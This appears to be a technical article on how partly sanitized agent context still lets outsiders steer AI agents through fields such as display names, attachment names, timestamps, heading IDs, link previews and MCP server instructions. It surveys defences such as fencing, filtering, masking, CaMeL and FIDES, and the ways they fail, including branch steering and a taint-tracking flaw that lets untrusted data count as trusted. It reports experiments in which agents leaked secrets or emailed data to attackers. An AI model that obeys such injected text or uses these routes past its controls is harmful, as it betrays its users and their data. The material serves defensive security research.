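# Residual channels in partly sanitized agent context and how to bound them

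## What partial sanitization leaves in an agent's context

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools, for example to read a mailbox, fetch a web page or run a command. It chooses each step based on what the last one returned. Strangers write much of that returned text, and some of them are trying to take control of the agent. Developers therefore sanitize the text before the model reads it by marking it as untrusted, deleting suspicious passages or hiding it altogether. They usually sanitize only the body of a message or the text of a page. Sender names, file names, timestamps, the order of a list and the length of a hidden passage still reach the model, and an outsider can set many of them. Security researchers have studied leftover channels like these since the 1970s, mostly to keep secrets from leaking. With agents, a second concern is how far an outsider can influence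 the agent's actions through these channels.

### How the context is assembled

The *agent context* is everything the model reads when it chooses its next step. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe how it grows in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. It starts with only the system prompt, in which the developer explains how the agent should behave and what each tool does. The agent adds the user's request and sends the full context to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call. If the model returns a tool call, the agent runs the tool, adds the result to the context and sends everything to the model again, until the model treats the task as done.

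*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes tool results as the only part of the agent's context that comes from outside its trust boundary. That division is less clear for agents that run for months. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) lists stored memories, plugins, tool definitions, the clipboard and contact entries among the things a runtime can expose to the model. A contact entry, for example, may well hold a name that a stranger chose long ago.

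*Indirect prompt injection* exploits this arrangement. The attacker writes an email, a product review or a comment on a code repository, waits for a tool to fetch it, and relies on the model to mistake part of it for something else, typically an order from the user. The attacker never touches the system prompt or the user's request. This weakness is structural. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* that a language model processes one continuous stream of tokens, and nothing in the stream enforces a boundary between the developer's words and a third party's.

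Even a single tool result mixes sources. When a mail tool returns a message, the tool supplies the field names, the mail service supplies the message's identifier, and the sender supplies the subject and body. Choi and colleagues count the sender field as trusted because the mail service generates it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a defence for Google's model that marks the sender, subject and body alike, on the grounds that an attacker could control all three. The two positions are compatible if the sender field is split into address and display name, because a mail service can verify the address, but the display name is free text that the sender types in.

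### Five treatments of untrusted text

The simplest treatment keeps the text and adds a *fence*, a marker or separate container that identifies it to the model as untrusted data. Hines and colleagues tried three forms on GPT models from 2023: symbols before and after the text, a special character replacing every space, and a re-encoding of the whole text. With GPT-3.5, the symbols roughly halved the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the attack achieves its goal. The special character reduced it from about 50% to about 3%. Newer results are much worse. Dhouib and colleagues tested this kind of marking with the open model Gemma-4-12B on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted attacks. They measured an attack success rate of 43.9% with the marking and 39.5% with no defence.

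An attacker who knows the fence symbols can write them. *Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) addresses this by labeling each segment of the prompt with its type, trust rating and source, then signing the label and content together with a private key. A gateway rejects the whole prompt if any signature fails. Across 300 injection attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rate fell from 86.7% to zero. The labels and an added instruction to obey them account for that drop, not the signatures, because the attacks sat inside correctly signed untrusted segments. A signature proves where a segment came from, but the model must still obey the label. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) adds signed records of how each prompt descends from earlier ones and a tamper-evident chain for the agent's memory. It has the same limit, since an authentic record can still contain a file name that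 a stranger chose.

Filtering removes the dangerous part of incoming data and passes on the rest. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a small model that reads the user's instruction alongside the data and returns the data without the injected commands. The simpler method of deleting every imperative sentence would remove most of a harmless email listing the week's to-dos. Their filter cut attack success from over 40% to about 2%, averaged over several benchmarks, and lowered *utility*, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, by about 1%. They did not test attacks tuned by an optimization algorithm. A filter of this kind looks for instructions, so it leaves details such as an arrival time or a plausible file name in place.

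With masking, the agent never sees the untrusted text. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, replace each untrusted region of a web page with a placeholder that keeps its position and, if available, a label such as "review" or "advertisement". To learn about the hidden text, the agent asks a second model, which can answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or an item from a fixed list. No attacks succeeded in their strengthened version of WASP, a security benchmark for web agents. Masking multiplied the median cost per task on their own test sites by between 1.05 and 1.84.

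The second model comes from the *dual-LLM pattern*, which Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A *planner* chooses the agent's actions and never reads untrusted text. A *quarantined model* reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the planner requests the email, and the controller stores it and gives the planner only the name $VAR1. The planner then requests a summary of $VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as $VAR2 and shows it to the user when the planner requests it. Names like $VAR1 are *handles*, which let the planner pass on a value without reading it. Willison allowed one exception, in which the planner may see the quarantined model's output if software can check it against a fixed set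 of categories.

### Why sanitization is usually partial

All five treatments are normally applied as *partial sanitization*, meaning they remove, mask or mark some attacker-written content while other fields pass through. This is partly due to carelessness, but much of it is hard to avoid because the planner needs some of what the outsider supplies.

The planner needs names, structure and order in its context. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) considers an assistant that finds and moves files on request, and assumes an attacker who controls both file names and contents. If the assistant could see neither, it could not tell files apart. An agent also cannot press a button on a page whose layout it cannot parse, or identify "the latest email" without times. Labels, positions and timestamps each look harmless,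 but an outsider can vary them.

The masking system of Nikolić and colleagues leaves a small residual channel. When a site's owner has not labelled the untrusted regions, a model finds them using a copy of the page's code with the text stripped out. In their illustration, a job advertisement's title containing an injected command is replaced by a note that text of length 79 stood there. They conclude that nobody can manipulate the labelling, because the model sees only the page's architecture. However, the model also sees the number 79, which was chosen by whoever wrote the title. It seems unlikely that this number would make any model mislabel a page, but that depends on the model's behaviour, and stripping out the text is not enough to establish it.

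Stricter treatment can reduce the number of benchmark tasks an agent completes. Tool results often contain guidance the agent should follow, such as a notice that a password change needs the code just sent to the user's inbox. Dhouib and colleagues found that models trained to resist injection tend to stop at such a step and hand it back to the user. One training method, SecAlign++, reduced the share of tasks that Gemma completed with no attack present from 61.7% to 45.6% on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tool results may include legitimate instructions. Dongol (2026) makes the corresponding theoretical point in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* about noninterference, which roughly requires that changing one party's input not affect what another party sees or does. Full noninterference would rule out a useful agent, because such an agent lets untrusted content influence what it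 does.

### Lampson's problem, turned around

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a similar problem. A customer runs someone else's program, the service, on private data and wants to prevent it from passing the data on. The service may secretly work for its owner. Blocking it from writing the data to files or sending it in messages is not enough. The service can encode data in the bill that its owner receives. It can also open and close a file so that another program, by testing whether the file is busy, reads one bit at a time. Or it can vary its load on the machine so that an accomplice can read the data from changes in the system's speed.

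Lampson sorted these paths into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and *covert channels*, which carry information but aren't meant for communication. Total isolation would close them all, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical. Lampson proposed instead that the customer dictate what goes into each channel, a rule called masking (not the same as hiding text on a page). Where enforcing this rule takes too much work, a customer willing to accept some leakage can limit how much each channel carries. A bill in a suitably restricted form carries "a few bits or tens of bits", and eliminating the leak entirely takes far more work.

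Lampson was concerned with confidentiality, or keeping a secret from getting out. An attack on an agent's actions concerns *integrity*. An outsider sends information to the planner, and the harm is that the planner acts differently. Most of Lampson's method still applies in this direction, including listing the channels first and limiting those that are impractical to close. So does his caution that there is unlikely to be a rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

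Lampson's sender and receiver are accomplices who can agree on a code, and with a good enough code they can get a message through any amount of noise. A planner has no such agreement with the attacker, and a detail may reach it without changing what it does. The channel's capacity is therefore only an upper limit on the attacker's choice among outcomes, and the actual influence may be much smaller. This limit also doesn't measure how bad each outcome is, and a single bit can do harm if it decides whether the agent deletes a folder. Lampson also observed that a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas a service that does its job badly gives the customer wrong results. A misdirected agent is closer to the bad service, so its errors can be found if somebody looks for them.

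A *residual channel* is any property of the sanitized context that still varies with what the attacker does. The term is broader than "covert channel" because it includes properties meant to communicate, such as a display name, as well as those that are not, such as body length. Either is a residual channel if it reaches the planner and the attacker can change it.

### Which action, and which value

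A residual channel can affect an agent's *control flow* (which action it takes) or its *data flow* (which values go into the action). Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to send today's schedule to their boss. Before it reads anything, the agent fixes a plan to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third step to this plan, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

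Changing a value is easy to separate from changing what the agent does when the plan is fixed. It is harder when the agent decides as it goes, as the web agents of Nikolić and colleagues do. Suppose an attacker gets the quarantined model to answer "true" when asked whether an issue is marked critical. Only a value has changed, but if the agent works on critical issues, that value determines whether it works on this one. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call one form of it selection hijacking.

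Nor does the attacker need to smuggle in a command. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, describe a reviewing agent that reads, inside the paper under review, that leading experts consider it the best work in its field, and then marks it too generously. They state the property that this breaks as

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d),

where q is the user's request, d the data the agent has to read, δ an addition that does not bear on the right answer, and J the agent's decision. In their assessment, no defence they examined guarantees it. Measurements by Choi and colleagues point the same way. Agent defences that held injected instructions to a success rate of 0.7% or less let through up to 50% of attacks that passed off the attacker's data as trusted metadata, with forged delimiters among the means.

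### A mail agent with twenty messages

For example, a mail agent has to sort 20 messages. Software has masked every message body, so the agent's planner works from only four details per message.

| Field in each row | Permitted values | How a sender changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender display name | up to 40 characters | types it into the mail program's settings |
| Name of the one attachment | up to 60 characters | renames the file |
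| Arrival time | any second within one day | chooses when to send |
| Body length | 0 to 9,999 characters | writes more or less, or pads the text |

Exactly three of the 20 rows belong to the attacker, and nothing in the list identifies them. The attachment name can hold 60 characters, or about ten English words, which is enough for a short instruction, so it could carry an ordinary prompt injection past the mask. The arrival time and the body length cannot hold a sentence, but the attacker can still choose among thousands of values for each, though less precisely for the time because delivery takes a few seconds more or less. In this example, the attacker hopes to influence which message the agent puts first, or which folder it puts it in. Because the number of hostile rows stays at three throughout, the attacker cannot also signal through the count by sending, for example, two messages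 on some days and five on others.

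## Listing every field an attacker can write to

Finding an agent's residual channels means listing everything the planner sees and tracing each item back to the people who can change it. Operating-system researchers developed a method for this kind of search in the early 1980s, and it needs only a few changes to work for agents.

### The shared resource matrix

*Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) proposes searching for covert channels with a table. Each row is an attribute of a resource that programs share, such as a file's size or whether it is locked. Each column is an operation that a program can perform, such as opening or locking a file. The analyst marks a cell R if the operation reads the attribute and M if it modifies it. Only rows with both letters need attention, because information passes only if one program can change an attribute and another can detect the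 change.

Kemmerer's example is a small system with eight file operations, in which a program cannot lock a file for writing while another has it open for reading. This rule creates a channel like Lampson's busy file, because a program without permission to read the file can learn one bit by trying to lock it. Programs could both read and modify five attributes in the example, and could use two of them to send messages in this way.

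Some channels run through more than one row. Suppose logging in reads the password file and updates a list of active users, and another operation reads that list. The second operation never touches the password file, but what it reads may depend on the file's contents. Kemmerer therefore adds an R for each indirect reference and repeats this until no new ones appear.

The table makes the search more systematic but does not guarantee that it finds every channel. Deciding whether a row can carry a message "requires imagination and insight into the system being analyzed". A table based on an early design also misses channels that appear only in the finished code. In Kemmerer's example, the design sets no maximum size for the list of programs reading a file, but a real system would, so a program could fill the list and cause an error.

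### Adapting the table to an agent

An agent's inventory has one row for each property of the *sanitized view*, which is the context the model receives after sanitization. It doesn't need columns for operations, because the planner is the only reader that matters. When a specification left an operation's result open, Kemmerer assumed that the result might depend on every attribute. The same assumption suits a planner, since nobody can predict which parts of a language model's context won't affect its output. Every property that reaches the planner therefore counts as read, and most of the work is finding out who can modify each one.

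Five columns replace the operations: who can change the property, who assigns its final value, whether it reaches the planner, what range of values it can take, and what transforms it before it gets there. The first two are separate because trusted software often assigns a value that an outsider controls. For example, a program may correctly count the characters in a message, but the sender still controls the count.

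Kemmerer ignored a channel if the two programs already had permission to communicate. That exemption doesn't apply to an agent reading email, because anyone may email the user, but that doesn't give them permission to decide which message the agent opens first. Kemmerer's programs also needed some way to coordinate sending and receiving. An attacker has less to arrange, because the message can wait in the mailbox until the agent reads it on its own schedule.

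*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents and lists the channels through which an agent could still leak data: the timing of its calls, the size of its outputs, whether it makes a call at all, and its choice among permitted wordings or orderings. The same list works for incoming data and can help the analyst decide which rows to include. For each item in the context, the analyst can ask when it arrived, how long it is, whether it could have been absent, and which other permitted values or positions it could have had.

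Here is the inventory for the mail agent with 20 messages, assuming that the mail tool lists the newest message first.

| Property | Who can change it | Who assigns the final value | Reaches the planner | Range | What transforms it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display name | sender | sender | yes | up to 40 characters | tool enforces the limit |
| Attachment name | sender | sender | yes | up to 60 characters | tool enforces the limit |
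| Arrival time | sender, within a few seconds | receiving mail server | yes | 86,400 seconds in a day | delivery adds a delay |
| Body length | sender | masking software | yes | 0 to 9,999 | software counts the characters |
| Position in the list | any sender, through timing | mail tool | yes | 1 to 20 | tool sorts by arrival time |
| Body text | sender | sender | no | any text up to 9,999 characters | software replaces it with its length |
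| Number of hostile messages | nobody | fixed in this example | yes, but unmarked | 3 | nothing |

A message's position in the list was not one of the four details per message, and it is easy to overlook because it belongs to the list as a whole. It is also the kind of indirect reference Kemmerer described. If a developer deletes the arrival times to close that channel, the order of the rows still shows which message came first.

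### Extra rows in real mail tools

Google's Gmail server for agents uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, the server's search tool does not return full message bodies, but by default it returns each message's subject and a snippet. Google's *REST Resource*, which describes Gmail's message format, defines the snippet as a short part of the message text. A developer who masks only the body fields therefore still passes some of the body to the planner. A stricter setting drops the subject and snippet, leaving identifiers, addresses, dates and labels.

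An attacker may be able to set the date that the search tool returns. The tool returns only a day, which Google describes as the date of the message, and that day could come from either of two times. One is in the message's Date header, which the sender's mail program writes, so a sender can put any date there. The other is the time Google records when it accepts the message. Google calls its own time more reliable, although for mail imported from another service it can also be based on the header.

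Senders can influence Gmail labels, even though Google or the user's own filters assign them. If the user has a filter that labels every message with "invoice" in the subject, any sender can get that label. Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* advises users not to let an agent process mail from unverified sources. A developer might try to follow this advice with a search that excludes certain senders, but Gmail returns a whole thread if any message in it matches. An excluded sender's message can therefore arrive along with a colleague's.

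Tags that fence off untrusted text can add more fields to the list. The mail tool in claudette, an AI assistant distributed as a Rust package, wraps each message body in a tag to protect against injection. The opening tag holds the sender, subject and date. The sender writes at least the subject, so the tag itself contains untrusted text.

### What a page sanitizer leaves behind

A web page has far more properties than a list of emails. The masking system of Nikolić and colleagues is a useful example because they specify what it removes or replaces to make the stripped copy of a page that their labelling model reads. It replaces text with its length; image descriptions, titles and file names with fixed words; and the user-written parts of link addresses with placeholders. It removes scripts, styles and vector graphics entirely.

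The labelling model still receives tags, class names, IDs, roles and data attributes, which are extra values that a site attaches to elements, often for its own scripts. Its input also shows how the elements nest and how long each text was. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the site's owner is honest. Most of this structure comes from the owner, but many sites also build some of it from what their users write.

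| What remains | How a site's users could influence it |
|---|---|
| Text length | by writing more or less |
| Tags and nesting | by using lists, headings or quotations, or by replying to replies |
| IDs | by writing a heading, if the site builds the ID from its words |
| Class names | by naming a code block's programming language, if the site copies that name into the class |
| Data attributes | by choosing a username or title, if the site stores it there |
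| Roles | usually not at all |

The IDs deserve the most attention. Many sites that let users format posts build each heading's ID from its words so that people can link to the heading. The published rules remove the heading's text but keep its ID, so on such a site the words would survive with hyphens between them, leaving enough room for a short instruction to the labelling model. Nikolić and colleagues measured how well the model's labels matched human ones on Booking, Reddit and GitLab, but that comparison does not test whether a hostile user could mislead the model.

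Replacing IDs and data attributes with plain numbers would close this gap, though the model may label less accurately without meaningful names. The Booking results suggest this loss might be tolerable. Most class names there are meaningless strings, yet the model missed only about 7% of the kinds of untrusted element that people had marked, compared with about 10% on GitLab and none on Reddit.

The labelling model's mistakes affect what the planner reads, so a user who influences the labels indirectly influences the planner, much as the password file affected the list of active users. Nikolić and colleagues tested the effect of a single mistake by leaving only the issue description, which contained the attacks, unmasked. The attack success rate was 6%, compared with 17% for an undefended agent and 8% for an agent with only a warning in its prompt. The margins of error were 5 to 8 percentage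 points, so the masked agent may have been no safer than the one with the warning.

Even with perfect labels, users can change parts of the planner's view of the page. Each placeholder combines a name chosen by the site's owner with a number, such as "merchant-name:3". If the numbers follow the order of the page, adding an entry near the top changes the numbers below it. The labelling instructions also require the model to leave scores and counts calculated by the platform visible. These include average ratings, which users determine by voting.

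An attacker can sometimes add a whole row. Nikolić and colleagues describe a user who asks the agent to add "stefan01" to a project. The agent types "stefan" into the member search, and the results include an attacker who has registered a username also starting with "stefan". The page masks the username, but the planner still receives an extra candidate.

### Fields that enter without a request

An inventory based on what the user asked for will miss fields that the agent's software adds automatically. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) calls attacks through such fields *implicit prompt injection*. When a user mentions a link, many assistants fetch the page and add a preview to the context. The preview can include the page's title and a description from its metadata, which a browser doesn't normally display on the page. An attacker can thus get text to the model that the user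 neither asked for nor saw.

Lan and colleagues tested this with an agent built on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model. The user asked only for a summary of a page, and the agent's context contained a secret. The attacker controlled the title, description, body text, link text and up to three redirects. The software cut each field to 500 characters but did not otherwise clean it. Over 480 runs, the agent sent the secret to the attacker about 89% of the time. The same fields could also carry instructions for other actions. The 89% rate probably doesn't apply to stronger models or better-defended agents, because the system prompt did little more than explain the tool format.

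In the mail example, link previews could undo the masking. If the mail tool expanded links inside the hidden message bodies, the title of a linked page would put the attacker's words back into the context. The table above has no row for page titles.

Error messages can also contain text written by an attacker. Arcade, which supplies tools for agents, documents a mail tool that by default refuses to forward a message if it cannot include some of the images, and returns an error naming each missing image. If those names come from the original message, its sender can write text that appears only when forwarding fails, so someone who inspects only successful calls will miss this field.

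### The same field in different clients

Whether a field reaches the planner can also depend on the *client*, the program that connects the model to its tools. An MCP server supplies a description of each tool and can also send general instructions when the client connects. Han (2026), in *Nothing Breaks*, tested attacks through both. The agent had to edit a server's security settings. The attack was a plausible technical note claiming that a quantum-resistant encryption method caused connection failures and recommending an older one. A fixed program then checked whether the agent had removed the quantum-resistant method.

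Tool descriptions reach the model in every client, because a model cannot choose a tool without seeing its description. The instructions text does not always reach the model. The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, does not pass it on, and the attack succeeded in 0 of 40 runs there. When Han changed the setup to pass the text to the model, the attack succeeded in 40 of 40. Two teams using the same server through different clients could therefore need different inventories.

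Han also read the source code and documentation of other clients, without running the attack on them. Goose, OpenAI's Codex CLI and LibreChat all put the instructions text into the trusted part of the prompt, and the MCP specification suggests that clients may do so. Goose first removes one type of hidden character from the text, but an attack in plain language passes through unchanged. The outcome also depends on the model. With Claude Sonnet 5, the same kind of attack, placed in a document, failed in all 30 runs. A field still belongs on the list, because the next model may respond differently to it.

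The safest way to fill in the "reaches the planner" column is to record exactly what the client sends to the model. The analyst can then change one thing an outsider controls at a time, for example by sending the same email with a longer body or a different attachment name. Comparing the two recorded contexts shows every property that changed, and each needs a row. The comparison reveals fields that the documentation leaves out, but it doesn't show how the model will behave. The analyst should repeat it for failed calls and empty results, and again after every update to the client or a tool.

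Even careful testing covers only the changes that someone thought to try. The inventory should therefore treat every other field as untrusted until someone finds the code that assigns its value and traces each input to a source that no outsider can change. Naming the program that assigned the value isn't enough, because the body length in the mail example would then count as trusted. The date in Google's search results would also start out as untrusted. Sending a message with a false Date header would reveal which of the two times the tool uses, but even if it uses Google's own time, the sender still chooses which day to send the message.

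## What noninterference requires of an agent

Few useful agents achieve full *noninterference*, in which nothing an outsider controls can change what the agent does. Many formal security claims about agents are weaker versions of this condition that differ in what an attacker can still do.

### The 1982 definition

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference in 1982 for a computer shared by several groups of people. One group does not interfere with another if nothing it does affects what the other group sees. The formal test takes any sequence of commands w and deletes every command that the first group gave, which leaves a shorter sequence, purge(w). Noninterference requires

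output(w) = output(purge(w))

for every w, where the output is what the second group sees. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, credits it with a formal basis for military systems that hold data at several levels of secrecy. In such a system the first group works with secrets that the second group has no clearance to see.

For integrity, the first group is the outsiders who write to the agent, and the output is what the agent does. Deleting the outsiders' commands would mean comparing the agent's actions when its mailbox contains their messages and when it doesn't. Keeping the messages and varying their contents is often easier, but that comparison cannot show whether the agent reacts to the number of messages.

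### Applying it to an agent

Let t be the trusted input, such as the system prompt and the user's request. Let a be everything outsiders control, and r the random numbers that the models use when they choose their words. The *observable trace* T(t, a, r) is the sequence of proposals, replies and executed calls in one run, without the contents of handles. The agent satisfies noninterference if

T(t, a, r) = T(t, a′, r) for all t, a, a′ and r.

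The trace leaves out the contents of handles, so an agent can send text that an attacker wrote and still pass this test, as long as it sends the same handle to the same person at the same step.

The condition holds if the planner sees only a sanitized view that is constant in a. Suppose that the view before step i depends only on t, r and the earlier steps. Suppose also that step i, including whether the software executes the call, depends only on that view, t and r. The proof compares a run on a with a run on a′:

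1. Before the first step, both runs give the planner the same view, so the first step is the same.
2. If all steps before step i are the same, the view before step i is the same, and so is step i.
3. By induction, the whole traces are equal.

The difficult part is building software that makes the view constant. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents with long-term memory, includes a similar proof by induction. Its protected model receives only trusted content, handles and constant tokens. When a tool produces untrusted output, the model receives a fixed acknowledgement and, for some calls, an approval decision. The model derives the handle's name from the operation, so the name cannot carry information about the output.

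Noninterference also requires that untrusted data not affect the planner's random numbers. If the planner and the quarantined model drew from one stream, a long email could make the quarantined model use more numbers and so change which ones the planner gets. *Trident* (2026), an agent design with a theorem about bounded influence, avoids this by giving each model its own stream, indexed by call number.

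Now suppose the view also includes one file name. The user asks the mail agent to move invoices to a folder, and an attacker sends a message with an attachment. The planner proposes moving the message if the attachment is called "invoice.pdf" but not if it is called "holiday.jpg". The trusted input and random numbers are the same in both runs but the traces differ, so noninterference fails, even though the file name contains no instruction and the agent does what the user asked.

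A visible file name does not always violate noninterference, because a planner might ignore it. Watching a single run cannot confirm that the planner does so, since noninterference is a relation between runs. A proof needs an adequate model of both runs, and *PACE* (2026) points out that a tool's code may not provide one because the agent chooses the tool's inputs. The paper therefore uses noninterference as a standard for comparison and does not claim that its defence achieves it.

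### Chance, stopping and hidden dependence

The definition above fixes the random numbers. A weaker version requires only that the probability of each trace stay the same whatever the attacker does. Suppose an agent flips a coin to decide which of two messages to open first, and an attacker's file name reverses the result. Every run changes, but each message still comes first half the time, so the agent fails the definition above but passes the weaker one. An attacker who cannot predict the coin gains nothing from the reversal. Users of a hosted model often cannot fix its random numbers, so they have to compare how often each trace occurs over many runs.

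Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, weaken the condition further by allowing a small difference ε in the probability of one bad event, such as a forbidden tool call:

|Pr(bad event | attacker's input) − Pr(bad event | harmless input)| ≤ ε.

The two inputs must agree on whatever information the policy lets the agent use. An agent can satisfy noninterference even if an attacker can freely reorder the user's messages, as long as reordering is not the bad event. The value of ε also matters when an attacker can make many attempts. At ε = 0.01, 1,000 separate attempts could cause up to ten extra bad outcomes on average.

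Many theorems are also *termination-insensitive*, meaning an attacker may still affect whether the program finishes, but nothing else. A *termination-sensitive* theorem rules out that influence too. The invented example below shows that combining the termination-insensitive version with probabilities is harder than it looks.

| Outcome | Harmless email | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent files the message under Work | 60% | 30% | 30% |
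| Agent files the message under Personal | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Agent never finishes | 0% | 30% | 0% |

Attack A only stops some runs, whereas attack B redirects them. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, distinguish the two by asking whether a third set of probabilities, adding up to at most 100%, can be at least as large as both original sets for every finished outcome. For attack A, 60% and 40% meet this condition, but attack B violates it because it would need 60% and 70%, which add up to 130%.

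Comparing only the runs that finish gives the wrong definition of noninterference. In attack A, 43% of finished runs end in Work instead of 60%, so this comparison would make stopping look like redirection. Half the sum of the differences between finished outcomes provably cannot exceed the average chance of not finishing. For attack A, both figures are 15%.

An agent run that a security check blocks counts as not finishing. An attacker who can trigger the check can therefore keep the agent from doing its job without violating a termination-insensitive guarantee.

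Claims also differ in which flows of information they cover. In an *explicit flow*, untrusted data ends up in a value, such as the recipient of an email. In an *implicit flow*, it determines which step happens. Software that attaches labels to data can easily miss implicit flows, as in this program:

```
x = true
y = true
if email_asks_for_payment: x = false
if x: y = false
if y: pay()
```

Suppose the software marks a variable as untrusted only when the program changes it inside a branch that untrusted data selected. Two variables, x and y, start out true and trusted. The program sets x to false if an email asks for payment, sets y to false if x is still true, and pays if y is still true. If the email asks for payment, x becomes false and untrusted, so the program skips the line that changes y and pays while y is still marked as trusted. If the email doesn't ask, x stays true and trusted,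 so y becomes false but stays trusted, and the program doesn't pay. The email determines the value of y, yet y always counts as trusted. Garby and colleagues found this flaw in CaMeL, one of the best-known agent defences, using an example in which the program leaks a bank balance.

### Endorsement and robust declassification

*Endorsement* is an explicit decision to let untrusted data influence something trusted. Garby and colleagues give the example of an agent that answers an email and puts the email's category in the subject line. A quarantined model chooses the category, so the category is untrusted, and the mail tool rejects untrusted subjects. The program endorses the category only if it is on a fixed list. If the list has n categories, the attacker can choose among at most n subjects, and that choice carries at most log₂ n bits.

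In this system, an endorsement has no effect inside a branch that untrusted data selected, so untrusted text cannot trigger one directly. The program must therefore endorse the category before checking it against the list, because checking an untrusted value would make the branch untrusted.

Repeated endorsements are riskier. If a program endorses an attacker's text and a model then writes code based on it, that code runs as trusted and can endorse more data. Garby and colleagues suggest marking every endorsed value and refusing to endorse it again. They have not yet proved what this safeguard or the fixed list achieves.

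A fixed list doesn't help when a user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, because the account number could be anything. Only the user's decision to trust the file justifies endorsing that number.

*Declassification* is the equivalent for secrets, a decision to release them to someone who could not otherwise see them. It is *robust* if an attacker cannot influence the decision. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives a policy for an agent that posts messages to a Teams channel. The agent may post a message that reveals something new to the channel's members if its context is trusted, but otherwise it must ask the user before posting anything that some members are not already allowed to read. The policy depends on correct labels, because if the software wrongly labels a sender's file name as trusted, that sender can influence which secrets the agent releases.

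### CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) builds on Willison's dual-LLM pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes how the planner reads the user's request and writes restricted Python code for the whole task. An interpreter runs the code and calls the tools. A quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text, and the interpreter stores each value with a record of its sources and permitted readers. Before every tool call, a policy function checks the arguments and their records, then allows or denies the call.

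*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's guarantee *control-flow integrity*, which means that every run stays within a program that trusted information determined in advance. Untrusted data cannot add a new path to the program, but it can select one that is already there. In *branch steering*, an attacker uses false observations to push the agent down an existing path that is harmful. Because CaMeL permits this, its guarantee is weaker than noninterference.

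The protection depends on the program. In one of the tests by Garby and colleagues, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tools to call. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policy checks turned off, although neither added a path to the program.

The policy checks rely on the interpreter to track where values came from. Besides the skipped branch, Garby and colleagues found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer string made it count as trusted, and that CaMeL's loop for retrying failed programs could leak a secret bit by bit. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's dynamic typing, exceptions and reflection make programs too hard to analyse for strong guarantees about information flow, and recommends a purpose-built language.

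CaMeL also depends on the user's request being trustworthy, which it may not be when the "user" is another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL with no policies configured, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinating agent's request to the messaging agent contained the summary, which included an instruction planted in a database entry. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and added an email that sent the applicants' data to an outside address.

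One remedy passes untrusted values between agents in a separate field that the receiving planner cannot read. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent individually, and zero with the separate field. This version still permits branch steering.

### FIDES

FIDES, developed at Microsoft, lets the planner choose one step at a time. It labels all data for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and confidentiality (for example, with a list of permitted readers). Data derived from several sources carries all of their restrictions. If a tool returns a value that would make the context less trusted, FIDES stores the value and gives the planner a handle to it instead. The planner can query a quarantined model about the value and read the answer, but reading it usually makes the context untrusted.

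A check before each consequential action protects integrity. A strict policy requires both the choice of tool and its arguments to be trusted. A looser policy also accepts untrusted yes-or-no answers, because each carries only one bit.

The formal guarantee for secrets, called *explicit secrecy*, is that if two runs take the same path and start from data that differs only in its secrets, they make the same changes to public data. The guarantee does not cover what an observer could learn from which path the agent took. Garby and colleagues note that the formal result treats the model as deterministic, although most agents produce partly random output.

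Even if the tracking works perfectly, its value depends on which fields are initially marked untrusted. Microsoft describes hiding the untrusted parts of a tool result while leaving its structure and other data visible. An outsider who can add an item to a list can change that visible structure.

In one of FIDES's own test runs, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The software hid the subject of each transaction but labelled amounts and dates as trusted, even though anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount. The agent judged a large transaction to be suspicious and changed the password, without breaking any policy.

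Microsoft has built experimental versions of this approach into GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, and into its own agent framework. GitHub's tool server labels each result as a whole, marking results from public repositories as untrusted and those from private ones as trusted. If a colleague copies a stranger's bug report into a private repository, the server labels the stranger's words as trusted.

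### The LLMbda calculus

LLMbda, designed by Garby and colleagues, is a small programming language for agents. Its programs can prompt a model, copy or clear a conversation, and run code that the model writes. Every value has a label, and every operation passes labels on, so code that a model writes in an untrusted conversation runs as untrusted. The program stops if a branch selected based on untrusted data would add to a trusted conversation. This avoids the kind of leak found in CaMeL.

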